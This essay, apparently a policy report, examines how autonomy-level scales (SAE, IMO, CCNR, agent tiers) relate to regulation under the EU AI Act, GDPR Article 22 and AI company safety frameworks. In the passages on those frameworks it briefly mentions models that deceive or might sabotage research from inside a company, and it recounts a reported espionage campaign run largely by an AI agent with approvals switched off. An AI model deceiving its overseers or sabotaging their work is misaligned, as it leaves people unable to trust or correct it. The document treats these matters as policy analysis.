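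The hotline study suggests that Green's conclusion is too broad, but his remedy allows for such cases. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. This would take far more work than checking whether a human was involved.

### An interest in being judged by a person

Defenders of a cut-off can reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. Someone who missed loan payments during an illness may want to explain this to a person who can understand and respond, even if software makes fewer mistakes than bank staff. Whether a person considered their case is close to a yes-or-no question, so a threshold suits it better than a scale of risk.

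A cut-off also takes little work to apply in clear cases. A bank that refuses loans automatically can tell that Article 22 applies without measuring its software's error rate or estimating the harm. Some companies will respond by adding a reviewer who really listens, and their customers will be better off.

This argument is a good defence of the right to ask for a human, but a weak reason to make a bias audit depend on the same kind of threshold. A biased tool that marks down a candidate harms them whether its score counts for 45% or 55% of the decision. The saving also shrinks in borderline cases, where a regulator has to find out how much attention a clerk gives or how an employer weighs an interview.

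When a law's duties all disappear just short of full automation, companies have a reason to design systems that stop there. A few seconds of a clerk's time can cost less than an audit. Similarly, a Level 2 label kept Tesla outside California's testing rules. None of the New York studies found an employer giving a tool less weight to avoid these duties, so nobody knows how common this is. Regulators could weaken the incentive by tying some duties to what is at stake for the person, whoever decides. They could also test reviewers by slipping in wrong outputs, as Dratsch and colleagues did with the radiologists, and end a bank's exemption if its clerk confirmed all of them.

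## Tiers in the EU AI Act and in company safety frameworks

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bases most of its duties on what a system is for, so having a clerk click "confirm" matters much less than it does under Article 22 of the GDPR. Software that scores job applicants is in the same tier whether a recruiter checks every score or none of them.

Liu and colleagues describe the Act as a risk classification with four tiers. The main groups are below, with the dates as the EU amended them in July 2026:

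| Group | What puts a system in it | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | One of ten listed practices, such as social scoring | Nobody may sell or use it | February 2025 for eight, 2 December 2026 for two more |
| High-risk by use | A listed use, such as hiring, education, credit or policing | Risk management, documentation, logs, human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk by product | A role in the safety of a regulated product, such as a medical device | Largely the same | 2 August 2028 |
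| Transparency | Talking to people, or producing synthetic text, images or sound | Tell people, or mark the output | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for marking by older systems |
| Everything else | None of the above | Almost none | |

The National Law Review reports that the duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, so the amendment gave companies another 16 months. The amendment came from the same package as the proposal to rewrite Article 22.

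High-risk status depends on the potential harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026), so the top of the list ranks systems by harm. The transparency duties fit this ranking less well because they can apply alongside the high-risk ones. For example, a chatbot that interviews applicants is high-risk and must also tell them they are talking to a machine. Describing the Act as four tiers makes the transparency duties look like a separate rank.

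General-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have separate rules based on capability and scale. Every developer has to document its models, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" also have to test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate other models.

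### Where autonomy enters the Act

The Act defines an AI system partly as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", but it does not set out a scale of those levels. A system needs only some independence from people to meet this part of the definition.

ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) reports that the Commission considers AI agents fully covered by the EU AI Act, although the Act doesn't define "AI agent". Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in April that the rules for general-purpose AI were the main ones that applied to agents, according to Bertuzzi's *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (2026).

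The Act also lists autonomy among the criteria the European Commission uses to decide whether a model has systemic risk, alongside others such as the model's size, its tools and its number of users. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive", though the Commission calls its views on agents preliminary.

Autonomy matters most directly in Article 14, on human oversight, which applies only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* summarises the rule as requiring oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must usually confirm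 a match before anyone acts on it.

Matching oversight to autonomy is circular. If a regulator requires a person to approve the actions of a level 5 agent on Feng and colleagues' scale, the agent becomes level 4, which seems to call for less oversight. Article 14 makes more sense if "autonomy" means what the system could do without safeguards.

Two agents at the same level can also have different oversight. Safin and Balta distinguish a *checkpoint*, where an agent always pauses at a fixed step, from an *escalation*, where it pauses only when it judges that it needs help. An inspector can confirm a checkpoint from the design, but testing an escalation takes more work because it depends on how well the agent judges its own limits. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods that range from simple checklists to costly experiments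 on whether oversight works. A numbered autonomy level would fit on a checklist, but an inspector couldn't tell from it which kind of pause the agent has.

### One agent with two jobs

Suppose a company sells an agent that can browse the web, read files and fill in forms. It works alone but needs approval before the final step, which puts it at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. One customer uses it to book business trips, and it asks the traveller before paying. Another uses it to score 300 job applications, and it asks a recruiter before sending the rejections.

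| | Booking travel | Screening applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy level | 4 | 4 |
| Group under the Act | Transparency | High-risk by use |
| What people must be told | That they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | The same if the agent talks to them, and that the employer uses a high-risk system in the decision |
| Supplier's main duties | Build in the notice | Manage risks, check data quality, keep documents, build in logs and human oversight, register the system |
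| User's main duties | Almost none | Appoint competent overseers, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months |

The notice has been required since August 2026, as AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* explains, while the high-risk duties don't start until December 2027. The developer of the underlying model has the same duties in both cases.

Changing an agent's autonomy doesn't change its group. If the traveller lets the agent pay without asking, it rises to level 5 and still needs only the notice. If the recruiter directs every step and the agent only suggests a score for each applicant, it falls to level 1 and is still high-risk.

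The Act has an exception for systems in a listed use that pose no significant risk, for example because they only carry out a narrow or preparatory task. Software that converts CVs into a standard format might qualify. But the exception never covers a system that profiles people, as an agent does when it scores applicants.

Sorting by use is awkward when the seller didn't design the agent for a particular job. An employer who turns a general office agent into a hiring tool can become its "provider" under the Act and take on the supplier's duties. The Act imposes no extra duties for the travel agent that spends thousands of euros without asking, so the traveller would have to rely on contract and consumer law.

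### Separate thresholds for separate dangers

AI companies have written their own safety frameworks for dangers that might come from a model itself, whatever its customers use it for. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has four thresholds:

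| Threshold | What crosses it | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use them | Filter dangerous requests, control who is exempt, pay outsiders to find weaknesses, protect the model from theft |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | AI that can stand in for the few experts able to develop them | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of request, and propose ways to detect such threats early |
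| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | AI that people rely on heavily, with wide access and a moderate ability to act alone and deceive | Publish what its models can and tend to do, how it monitors them and how large the risk is |
| Automated research | AI that could replace all Anthropic's researchers, or that doubles the pace of AI progress | Log all critical development work, pursue ambitious security research, test alignment, get outside review |

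The third threshold treats autonomy as one condition among several. A model that can work alone for days doesn't cross it if nobody relies on the model or gives it access to anything important. This approach suits a partial order, because if one system crosses the threshold, any system at least as high on every condition crosses it too. It doesn't require deciding how much access makes up for how much autonomy.

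The first threshold doesn't depend on autonomy at all. A chatbot with no tools could cross it by answering questions.

The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have one. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

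The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. When a model crosses one, the company reviews the case for releasing it safely. The framework also recommends how well to protect the model from theft, with the strictest protection for AI that could fully automate research. It treats misalignment separately and more tentatively.

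These frameworks rate each danger on its own short scale, so a model has several ratings and no overall level. A model that is High for biology and below High for cyberattacks can't be ranked against one with the opposite ratings. The first needs filters on questions about pathogens, which would do little to stop the second from breaking into a bank's computers.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each once gave autonomy its own threshold, and all three have moved away from it. In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) explains that these abilities didn't require such safeguards at the levels first considered. Reaching those levels would instead prompt more testing. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked "model autonomy" alongside biology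 and cyberattacks, but the 2025 version moved long-range autonomy to a list of topics for further research. Google DeepMind dropped its autonomy level in 2025. The companies still test how long models can work alone, mainly because that affects other dangers.

### What happened to the AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's original 2023 policy ranked both models and safeguards on a single scale of *AI Safety Levels* (ASLs), starting at ASL-1 for systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe. The company took the idea from biosafety levels, which run from 1 to 4 and set the precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

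Biologists rate the danger of an organism separately from the precautions needed to work with it. They sort organisms into risk groups, but a laboratory's biosafety level also depends on the work being done. Growing large amounts of a virus can require a higher level than testing a patient's sample for it. Anthropic's first policy used one number for both the danger of a model and the precautions it required.

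In October 2024 Anthropic limited the term "ASL" (AI Safety Level) to sets of safeguards and added a separate list of capability thresholds that determined when to upgrade them. This made the levels more like the biosafety levels they were modeled on. In March 2025 the company split its threshold for AI research in two. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below, saying that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

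The safeguards were also hard to rank. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 security so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. For biological weapons, the company was more worried about many users getting past a model's filters than about theft. The main concern with AI research was that a model might sabotage work from inside the company, which better security against theft wouldn't prevent.

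Anthropic split its single series of safety levels in 2024, and its February 2026 rewrite dropped the levels for future models. Anthropic found a fixed list of controls for each level "overly rigid", so it now specifies what a developer should be able to argue about the risk. It still uses "ASL-3" as a name for its existing protections.

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to bringing the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In the new one, the company separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations alone. Replacing the ladder didn't require this change. Outsiders also now find it harder to tell when Anthropic has fallen short, because they can check a list of controls more easily than they can judge whether an argument is "strong". GovAI thinks that honesty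 about constraints is, on balance, better than promises a company won't keep.

### A threshold crossed in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with the company's other documents.

A company meets this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal pace, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. For example, if computing power and training efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Twice that pace would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

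Anthropic based its filing on expectations about future models and the overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The day before, it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its new Claude Mythos 5.2 didn't meet the threshold. The two statements can both be true because the filing was about a trend rather than a single model.

The evidence had been close to the threshold for months. METR calculated from figures in the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company hadn't crossed the threshold by mid-July. In November AP (2026) reported an independent finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had also made the test stricter between April and July. Progress now has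 to be twice as fast as the fastest pace the company had sustained without much help from AI, as well as twice as fast as it would otherwise expect.

This didn't require any agent to move up an autonomy level. Thousands of agents that each ask for approval could speed up research more than a few that work without it. The determination also doesn't mean that any model had crossed the weapons thresholds, but Anthropic thinks faster research could quickly lead to such dangers. Its recommendations for this threshold therefore include stricter protection against misuse.

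Anthropic is still working out what the determination means in practice. Its policy requires full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold, but it is unclear how this applies when the company's overall pace has crossed it and no named model has. Outsiders also can't check the forecast, because the filing doesn't specify which future models it refers to or how much faster they will make progress.

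### Singapore's factors and American size limits

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which is voluntary guidance and doesn't sort agents into tiers. It says companies should consider how much harm an agent could do and how likely that harm is. The amount of harm depends on factors such as the agent's access to sensitive data and whether its actions are reversible. The agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task affect the likelihood.

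The guidance then recommends limiting an agent's tools and access, and requiring human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible payment. This is close to Safin and Balta's approach of adjusting reach and supervision together. A company could follow the guidance without giving the agent a number. But because the guidance is voluntary and leaves the weighing to each company, two companies could reach different conclusions about the same agent.

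American state laws focus on the developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties, including publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also places its main duties on large developers. GovAI describes the companies' own frameworks as a foundation for both laws.

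Size is easy to check, and large developers can probably afford the paperwork, but size is a rough guide to danger. A small firm could give an existing model control of a factory without being covered by either law. Large developers have to publish a framework even if their customers mostly use the models to write emails.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk treats autonomy as a yes-or-no condition, as laws on automated decisions do. The definition includes cases where a model carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, if this could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

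### Which rules an autonomy scale could distort

An ordered autonomy scale can mislead a regulator only where a rule leaves room for it:

| Rule | What it sorts by | Could an autonomy scale distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act's prohibited and high-risk groups | Use and potential harm | Hardly, except through the exception for minor tasks |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Risk, autonomy and context | Yes |
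| AI Act, systemic risk | Capability and scale | Somewhat, when the Commission designates a model |
| Company thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks | What a model can help someone do | Very little |
| Anthropic's misalignment threshold | Reliance, access, autonomy and deception | Somewhat |
| Anthropic's automated research threshold | Ability to replace researchers, or pace of progress | Very little |
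| Singapore's guidance | Several factors, including autonomy | Yes, if a company scores only autonomy |
| California and New York | Computing power and revenue | Not when selecting developers |

Article 14 is the most open to misuse of autonomy levels because it mentions a "level of autonomy" without defining it. An employer could report that its hiring agent is at level 1 and needs little oversight, even though the recruiter accepts every score the agent gives. This would ignore the risk and the context, which Article 14 also mentions, but a level number is easier to write down than either. The damage would be limited, since the agent would still be classed as high-risk and the other duties that come with that would still apply.

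### Whether to add tiers for agents

Liu and colleagues think the AI Act fails to account for agents because they became common only after the EU wrote it. The Commission says the Act does cover agents, but Liu and colleagues have a point that it fits them poorly, since the same general-purpose agent can book flights and screen applicants. A regulator could give an agent an autonomy tier before knowing what its customers will do with it, and Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates would give an independent body something definite to test.

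Autonomy can also reduce the human labor that misuse requires. Liu and colleagues cite a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to spy on about 30 targets. The agent carried out 80% to 90% of the attack without human help. Without it, the attackers would have needed more people or more time.

But an autonomy tier probably wouldn't have stopped the attackers. Claude Code's users can turn approvals off, so a certificate for the default setting wouldn't have described the setup the attackers used. If strict duties applied instead to every agent that *can* run unsupervised, they would cover a large share of programming tools, including those that work on a student's homework in a sealed folder.

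Tiers based on autonomy alone would also put an agent in a lower tier for requiring human approval, even if people approved its requests without reading them. They would rank the reading agent above the database agent. Adding reach as a criterion would help, unless a high autonomy score alone still put an agent in the top tier, as in Liu and colleagues' framework.

A narrower rule would fill most of the gap in the AI Act. Regulators could require safeguards, such as spending limits, logs and a way to stop the agent, whenever an agent can take a costly and irreversible action without human approval. The rule would cover the travel agent that pays for non-refundable flights by itself, but not the agent that reads web pages. SORA similarly bases its levels on the harm a flight could do and ignores who is steering. The rule would still depend on people taking approvals seriously, so an inspector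 would have to test the approvers as well as the agent.

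## Why the scales keep becoming ordered

Regulators can manage without a ranking by autonomy. The AI Act mostly sorts systems by use, and SORA sorts drone flights by the harm they could do. Yet engineers keep drawing up scales that run from human control to machine control. Readers even treat IMO's four degrees of autonomy as such a scale, although IMO said they were not in hierarchical order.

Five explanations are plausible. The human role may actually shrink in steps. Fields may copy one another's scales. Readers may mistake numbers for ranks, planners may want a series of stages to work through, and regulators and buyers may want a short label. All five could be true at once, so it helps to look for cases that each one fails to explain.

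### A human role that shrinks in steps

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how a person and a computer could share remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. Divers were nearing the limits of what they could safely do, and nobody could yet build a robot to replace them, so the realistic option was a remote-controlled vehicle with some help from a computer.

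Their ten levels describe how a person and a computer can divide a decision. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, reproduces a widely cited summary of them from 2000, which the table puts in plainer words:

| Level | What the computer does | What the person keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The whole decision |
| 2 | Lists all the options | A choice among all of them |
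| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | A choice among those few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The decision whether to use it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects in time | A brief veto |
| 7 | Acts, then reports | A report every time |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | A report on request |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it decides to | Perhaps a report |
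| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Nothing |

Each step takes something away from the person, so the order is real. But the steps take away different things, first choices, then consent, then information. The list also omits some possible designs. For example, a computer could show an operator every option and pick one itself if the operator didn't answer within 30 seconds. That system would be at level 2 for the choices it offers and near level 6 for its time limit.

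The point at which control passes to the machine is also debatable. Rødseth and Wennersberg put it between levels 6 and 7, because the person is effectively in control up to level 6. They therefore object to calling such scales "levels of autonomy". Sheridan himself helped refine the scheme in 2000 by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A computer can do a lot at one stage and little at another, so some pairs of systems are again incomparable.

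Shneiderman goes further and rejects the single line, which he had used in his own textbook. He treats automation and human control as separate axes and argues that a good design can be high on both. A camera can set the focus and exposure while the photographer decides what to photograph. This is a good objection to ranking whole devices, but a weaker one to ranking single functions, because a photographer who lets the camera focus no longer controls the focus.

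Performance also does not have to follow the order of the steps. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment in which people and computers that generated options jointly did worse than either did alone, although joint generation falls between the two on the scale.

A shrinking human role is a good explanation for the order of SAE's Levels 0 to 4 and of Feng and colleagues' five user roles. It explains IMO's degrees less well, since no single property increases at every step, but people still read them as a ladder.

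### How the car scale spread

The clearest chain of borrowing starts in Germany. In 2013 the Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) published a report on the legal consequences of vehicle automation that set out five levels. SAE International published its own scale in January 2014. Its committee wanted to start from existing work and "change only what is necessary", so it kept most of BASt's levels, renamed some and added a sixth for full automation. The international carmakers' association, OICA, then also adopted BASt's levels and aligned them with SAE's, including the sixth.

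River shipping came next. The Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine adopted levels for inland vessels in December 2018 and announced them in CCNR's *First International Definition of Levels of Automation in Inland Navigation* (2018). Rødseth and Wennersberg trace their structure to SAE's. The examples below come from CCNR's *Explanatory note related to the international definition of levels of automation* (2022):

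| Level | CCNR's name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | A boatmaster steers with the help of radar |
| 1 | Steering assistance | A regulator controls the rate of turn |
| 2 | Partial automation | Software helps to steer and controls the engines, and may warn of collisions |
| 3 | Conditional automation | Software steers and avoids collisions |
| 4 | High automation | Software steers between two canal locks, but needs a person to get through a lock |
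| 5 | Full automation | Software does everything, including locks and emergencies |

The names of CCNR's Levels 2 to 5 match SAE's, but its Level 1 is narrower. SAE's Level 1 covers software that controls either steering or speed, while CCNR's name and examples cover only steering. A vessel whose software controls only the engines has no obvious place on CCNR's scale. By leaving out that case, CCNR avoids having to rank steering-only and speed-only software, which are incomparable.

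CCNR kept six levels in its 2022 revision despite some practical difficulties. It found that some pilot projects had trouble stating a single level and that a combination often suited them better. It also saw a case for splitting Level 4, which covers both normal operation without help and the ability to deal with every failure, but said it had too little experience with that level to divide it.

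CCNR did think about what it copied, though. Like SAE, it treats remote control as separate from automation, but it also considers what happens when remote control fails. If the vessel's own automation can't keep it safe, the owner has to meet extra conditions, such as equipping the vessel so that a boatmaster aboard could take over immediately.

Work further removed from driving also borrowed SAE's levels. Eliot (2020), in *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning*, called them the "gold standard" and adapted them into seven levels for legal software. SAE had wanted its levels to be useful across disciplines, including law, and Eliot took this as support for reusing them. *Autonomy*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, builds on SAE's levels to describe how people and machines work together.

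Eliot quotes a scale for medical robots, by Yang and colleagues, that puts a robot under a surgeon's remote control at Level 0, where SAE puts a remotely driven car. A designer who borrows a scale can therefore also borrow its decisions about what to count. Eliot warns that a poor starting point can bring unwelcome features into a new scale.

Jim Reavis, chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has now extended the chain to AI agents. His *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2026) proposes six levels "deliberately echoing" SAE's. At Level 0 the AI only informs people. At Level 1 a person approves each action, and at Level 2 a person approves a whole plan. At Level 3 the agent acts within set limits, at Level 4 people mostly watch for trouble, and at Level 5 the agent can set its own goals.

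Reavis argues that cars and drones already have proportionate rules, in which the "controls, oversight requirements, and accountability mechanisms scale with the autonomy level." This is partly true of cars, since US crash-reporting duties increase between Levels 2 and 3, but it describes European drone rules poorly. Reavis contrasts an autonomous drone over a city with a hand-flown one in the countryside, so the two flights differ in both location and autonomy. Under SORA, a flight's level depends partly on the people below, but not on whether a pilot or software is steering.

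Reavis accepts that autonomy alone doesn't determine risk and suggests combining his levels with a list of what an agent can do. But he also suggests tying approval and review to the level. A business owner might approve a Level 1 agent and review it once a year, while a Level 4 agent might need an executive's approval and weekly reviews. He presents this as a draft and asks whether three levels would be enough.

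Copying explains why scales resemble one another, but it can't explain the first one. *A literature review on the levels of automation during the years* traces such schemes back to the late 1950s, long before BASt's scale. Copying also doesn't explain IMO's degrees, which are structured differently from SAE's levels.

### Numbers, words and the order of a list

IMO's degrees of autonomy are the best evidence that readers add a ranking to a scale that didn't have one. IFSMA called them levels within months, and IMO itself later wrote of "higher degrees".

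A survey of drivers shows people using numbered levels as a ranking, though in this case the levels really were ordered. Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, first held a workshop on digital assistants for cars. Six experts suggested several kinds of autonomy that don't obviously form a line, such as cooperative, negotiable and adaptive autonomy. Three of the researchers then reworked the ideas and ended up with Levels 0 to 4:

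- Level 0: the user does the task alone.
- Level 1: the system offers suggestions.
- Level 2: the system acts with approval.
- Level 3: the system acts unless the user objects.
- Level 4: the system acts alone.

They asked 126 people which levels would suit each of 14 functions, from changing a song to overtaking another car. This gave 1,764 answers, and 202 of them named more than one level. Only 30 had a gap, such as choosing Levels 1 and 3 but not 2. If people had picked the same number of levels at random, about 121 answers would have had a gap:

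127 × 6/10 + 48 × 7/10 + 18 × 3/5 ≈ 121

The three terms are for answers with two, three and four levels. An answer with all five levels can't have a gap. The benchmark is rough because some levels were more popular than others, but the difference is large.

Zepf and colleagues also trained software to predict people's choices. It treated the levels as unordered categories, like the football shirt numbers in Stevens's example, and sometimes recommended combinations such as Levels 0, 1 and 4. Experts who tried it found those combinations unintuitive because they expected neighbouring levels to go together.

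This doesn't show that the numbers caused the ranking, since the user's role shrinks at each level. IMO's list is less clearly ordered, but the word "degree" also suggests a rank because it describes an amount, and the list begins with a crewed ship and ends with a "fully autonomous" one. EASA ranks its air risk classes from a to d, so a ranking doesn't need digits. Numbers don't always suggest a ranking either, since passengers don't think a number 40 bus is better than a number 12.

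Researchers could separate these influences by showing some people IMO's list as it stands, and others the same four ships with letters instead of numbers, in a random order, or without the word "degree". If people ranked the ships the same way each time, the numbers would have little effect. Until someone does this, the claim that the numbers cause the ranking is mostly a guess.

People may also distinguish fewer levels than designers define. According to MITRE's *Automation in Aviation*, some aircraft operators recognise only three levels of automation. In the survey of drivers, the software could hardly predict from a function's characteristics when people would choose Level 3, "acts unless I object". Given one answer that included Level 3 and one that didn't, it would tell them apart 53% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. For Level 4 the figure was 71% to 74%, although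 people chose that level about as rarely. So people had no consistent idea of which functions suited Level 3. That doesn't establish that they confused it with the levels on either side, and the survey's levels were for a digital assistant, not SAE's levels of driving.

### Levels as a plan of progress

A scale from low to high is easy to read as a path from the present to the future. Eliot wanted his levels to be a "barometer" of progress in legal AI. The Pentagon's drone roadmaps used the Autonomous Control Levels similarly.

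The Defense Science Board's task force reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of autonomy levels for *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It called them "counter-productive" because they focused on the computer instead of on how it works with its operator. It also thought levels wrongly implied that machine intelligence comes in discrete steps and that a vehicle can stay at one level for a whole mission. According to Shneiderman, the Board found levels attractive but "unproductive" as a scientific basis for a roadmap.

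The task force thought the Pentagon used too little autonomy. It listed proven functions that deserved wider use, including automatic landing and automatic return to base when the control link fails. A drone could have both and still be flown by hand for most of a mission, so a roadmap that aimed to raise the whole aircraft's autonomy level might undervalue these functions.

The Defense Science Board proposed that, instead of using levels, planners ask which decisions belong to each rank of person involved, how the division of work changes during a mission, and what trade-offs a design makes between people and machines. Schuette's later Pentagon presentation, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, repeated this framework, which lets planners discuss progress without a single ordered scale.

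Sheridan seems to have been uneasy about his own scale's influence. Shneiderman quotes him as writing in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. In *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020), Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe raised a related objection to SAE's levels for cars, which they said draw attention to the machine's independence and away from what it depends on.

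Cars also haven't advanced one level at a time, since Waymo already runs Level 4 taxis in several cities while Level 3 cars are still rare. Users don't necessarily want the highest level, either. In Zepf and colleagues' survey, average preferences ranged from 0.53 for starting a film to 2.77 for giving a weather update, and most were between Levels 1 and 2.

A wish for progress can explain why organisations keep using an ordered scale, but it explains less well how the scale became ordered. The IMO drew up its degrees of autonomy to test treaties and had no plan to move ships from Degree One to Degree Four, but the degrees still became an ordered scale.

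### A short label for rules and contracts

BASt's levels came from a report about law, and SAE hoped that its own would help lawmakers decide which systems a rule should cover. SAE also called its levels "a useful short-hand that saves considerable time and effort".

An order makes this shorthand more useful. California's rules for testing autonomous vehicles can simply cover Levels 3 to 5. Six ordered levels allow only seven such cut-offs, including "all" and "none", while six unranked categories allow 2⁶ = 64 possible lists, and lawmakers might have to argue about each category separately.

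Buyers have similar reasons. Eliot thought that levels would let law firms compare products and see through sellers' exaggerated claims. Reavis wants companies to be able to describe their agents to boards, regulators and insurers.

*Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens, examines the wider habit of comparing different things by a common metric. Commensuration reduces varied information to numbers that people can compare easily, which helps explain its appeal to large organisations. An autonomy level similarly combines who steers, who watches and who takes over into one digit, though it is only a partial example because it gives a rank and not a measured amount.

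But a regulator who needs a short label doesn't have to rank autonomy. SORA has six levels, like SAE's scale, but bases them on ground and air risk. The IMO's MASS Code doesn't use an overall label.

### How well the evidence supports each explanation

| Explanation | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking human role | The definitions of several scales, including SAE's Levels 0 to 4 | That this is why designers chose a ranking |
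| Copying | Statements by SAE, Eliot, ORNL and Reavis about what they borrowed | That readers carry the habit over to unranked lists |
| Numbers that look like ranks | Readers' use of "levels" for IMO's degrees | That the numbers had this effect, and not the wording or the order of the list |
| A plan of progress | The Pentagon's roadmaps and Eliot's "barometer" | That planning makes scales ordered in the first place |
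| A short label | SAE's stated purpose and California's use of its levels | That the need for a label favours autonomy over some other ranking |

Copying from earlier scales is the explanation with the best evidence, because the borrowers acknowledge it. But copying can't explain the first ordered scale, which most likely came from tracking how the human role shrinks. People can hand over a single function in steps, as Sheridan and Verplank's operators could. Applying the same ordering to a whole ship or a general-purpose agent causes problems, because one function can become more automated while another becomes less so.

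People probably keep using scales they have found fault with because short labels are useful. CCNR kept its six levels even though some projects didn't fit a single level, and Reavis proposed new levels while acknowledging that autonomy doesn't determine risk. Neither gave this reason, so it is an inference from what they did.

IMO's degrees are the hardest case to explain. SAE's levels for cars were four years old by 2018, and people in shipping may have read IMO's new list with them in mind. The numbers, the word "degree" and the partial order of the last three would also have suggested a ranking. All of this would have made IMO's disclaimer easier to overlook, and the disclaimer is lost when someone shortens the list to "four levels of autonomy".

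## When an ordered scale misleads a regulator

Someone who reads IMO's four degrees as a ladder has made a mistake, but a fairly harmless one, because no ship ever had to meet a requirement on account of its degree. The mistake matters more once a rule uses a ladder to assign duties. The charge against ordered autonomy scales is therefore an argument about rules:

1. A rule ties its duties to a system's position on an autonomy scale.
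2. The danger that those duties address doesn't rise with the position.
3. The rule therefore demands too little of some systems and too much of others.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow yet. Suppose the duties start at level *c*. The order causes a mistake only if some system *a* below the line is more dangerous than some system *b* on or above it:

*a* < *c* ≤ *b*, but risk(*a*) > risk(*b*)

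If both systems are on the same side of the line, the same duties apply to both, so it makes no difference which one ranks higher. Other parts of the law can also limit the damage, as the AI Act's other high-risk duties do for hiring agents.

### Rules that fit the argument and rules that don't

Most of the rules discussed so far don't rank systems by autonomy. The MASS Code assigns duties by function, SORA by ground and air risk, and the UK's Automated Vehicles Act by a yes-or-no test. AI companies mostly set thresholds by what a model can do. The argument that an ordered scale misleads regulators therefore fails at its first step in all these cases.

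Five other schemes do use a position on an autonomy scale, if a scale with only two levels counts:

| Scheme | What the duties address | Does the problem grow along the scale? |
|---|---|---|
| US crash reporting | Crashes that only the company can explain | Yes, because from Level 3 up the system does all the driving |
| California's permits for testing cars | Unproven software on public roads | Not reliably, because Level 2 software can be unproven too |
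| The right to a human under Article 22 | Having nobody to hear one's case | Yes, because the problem arises when no person decides |
| New York's audits of hiring tools | Biased hiring | Not reliably, because a biased tool does harm at 45% of the decision as well as at 55% |
| Liu and colleagues' tiers for AI agents | Serious harm | No, because an unsupervised agent that only reads web pages goes in the top tier |

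The argument is therefore a sound objection to New York's audits and the tiers for agents, but not to crash reporting or the right to a human, because those two duties address something that does change with the level. It is partly right about California's permits. Removing the driver creates a new danger, so a permit makes sense at the upper levels, but the cut-off left out Tesla's software while ordinary drivers were trying it on public roads.

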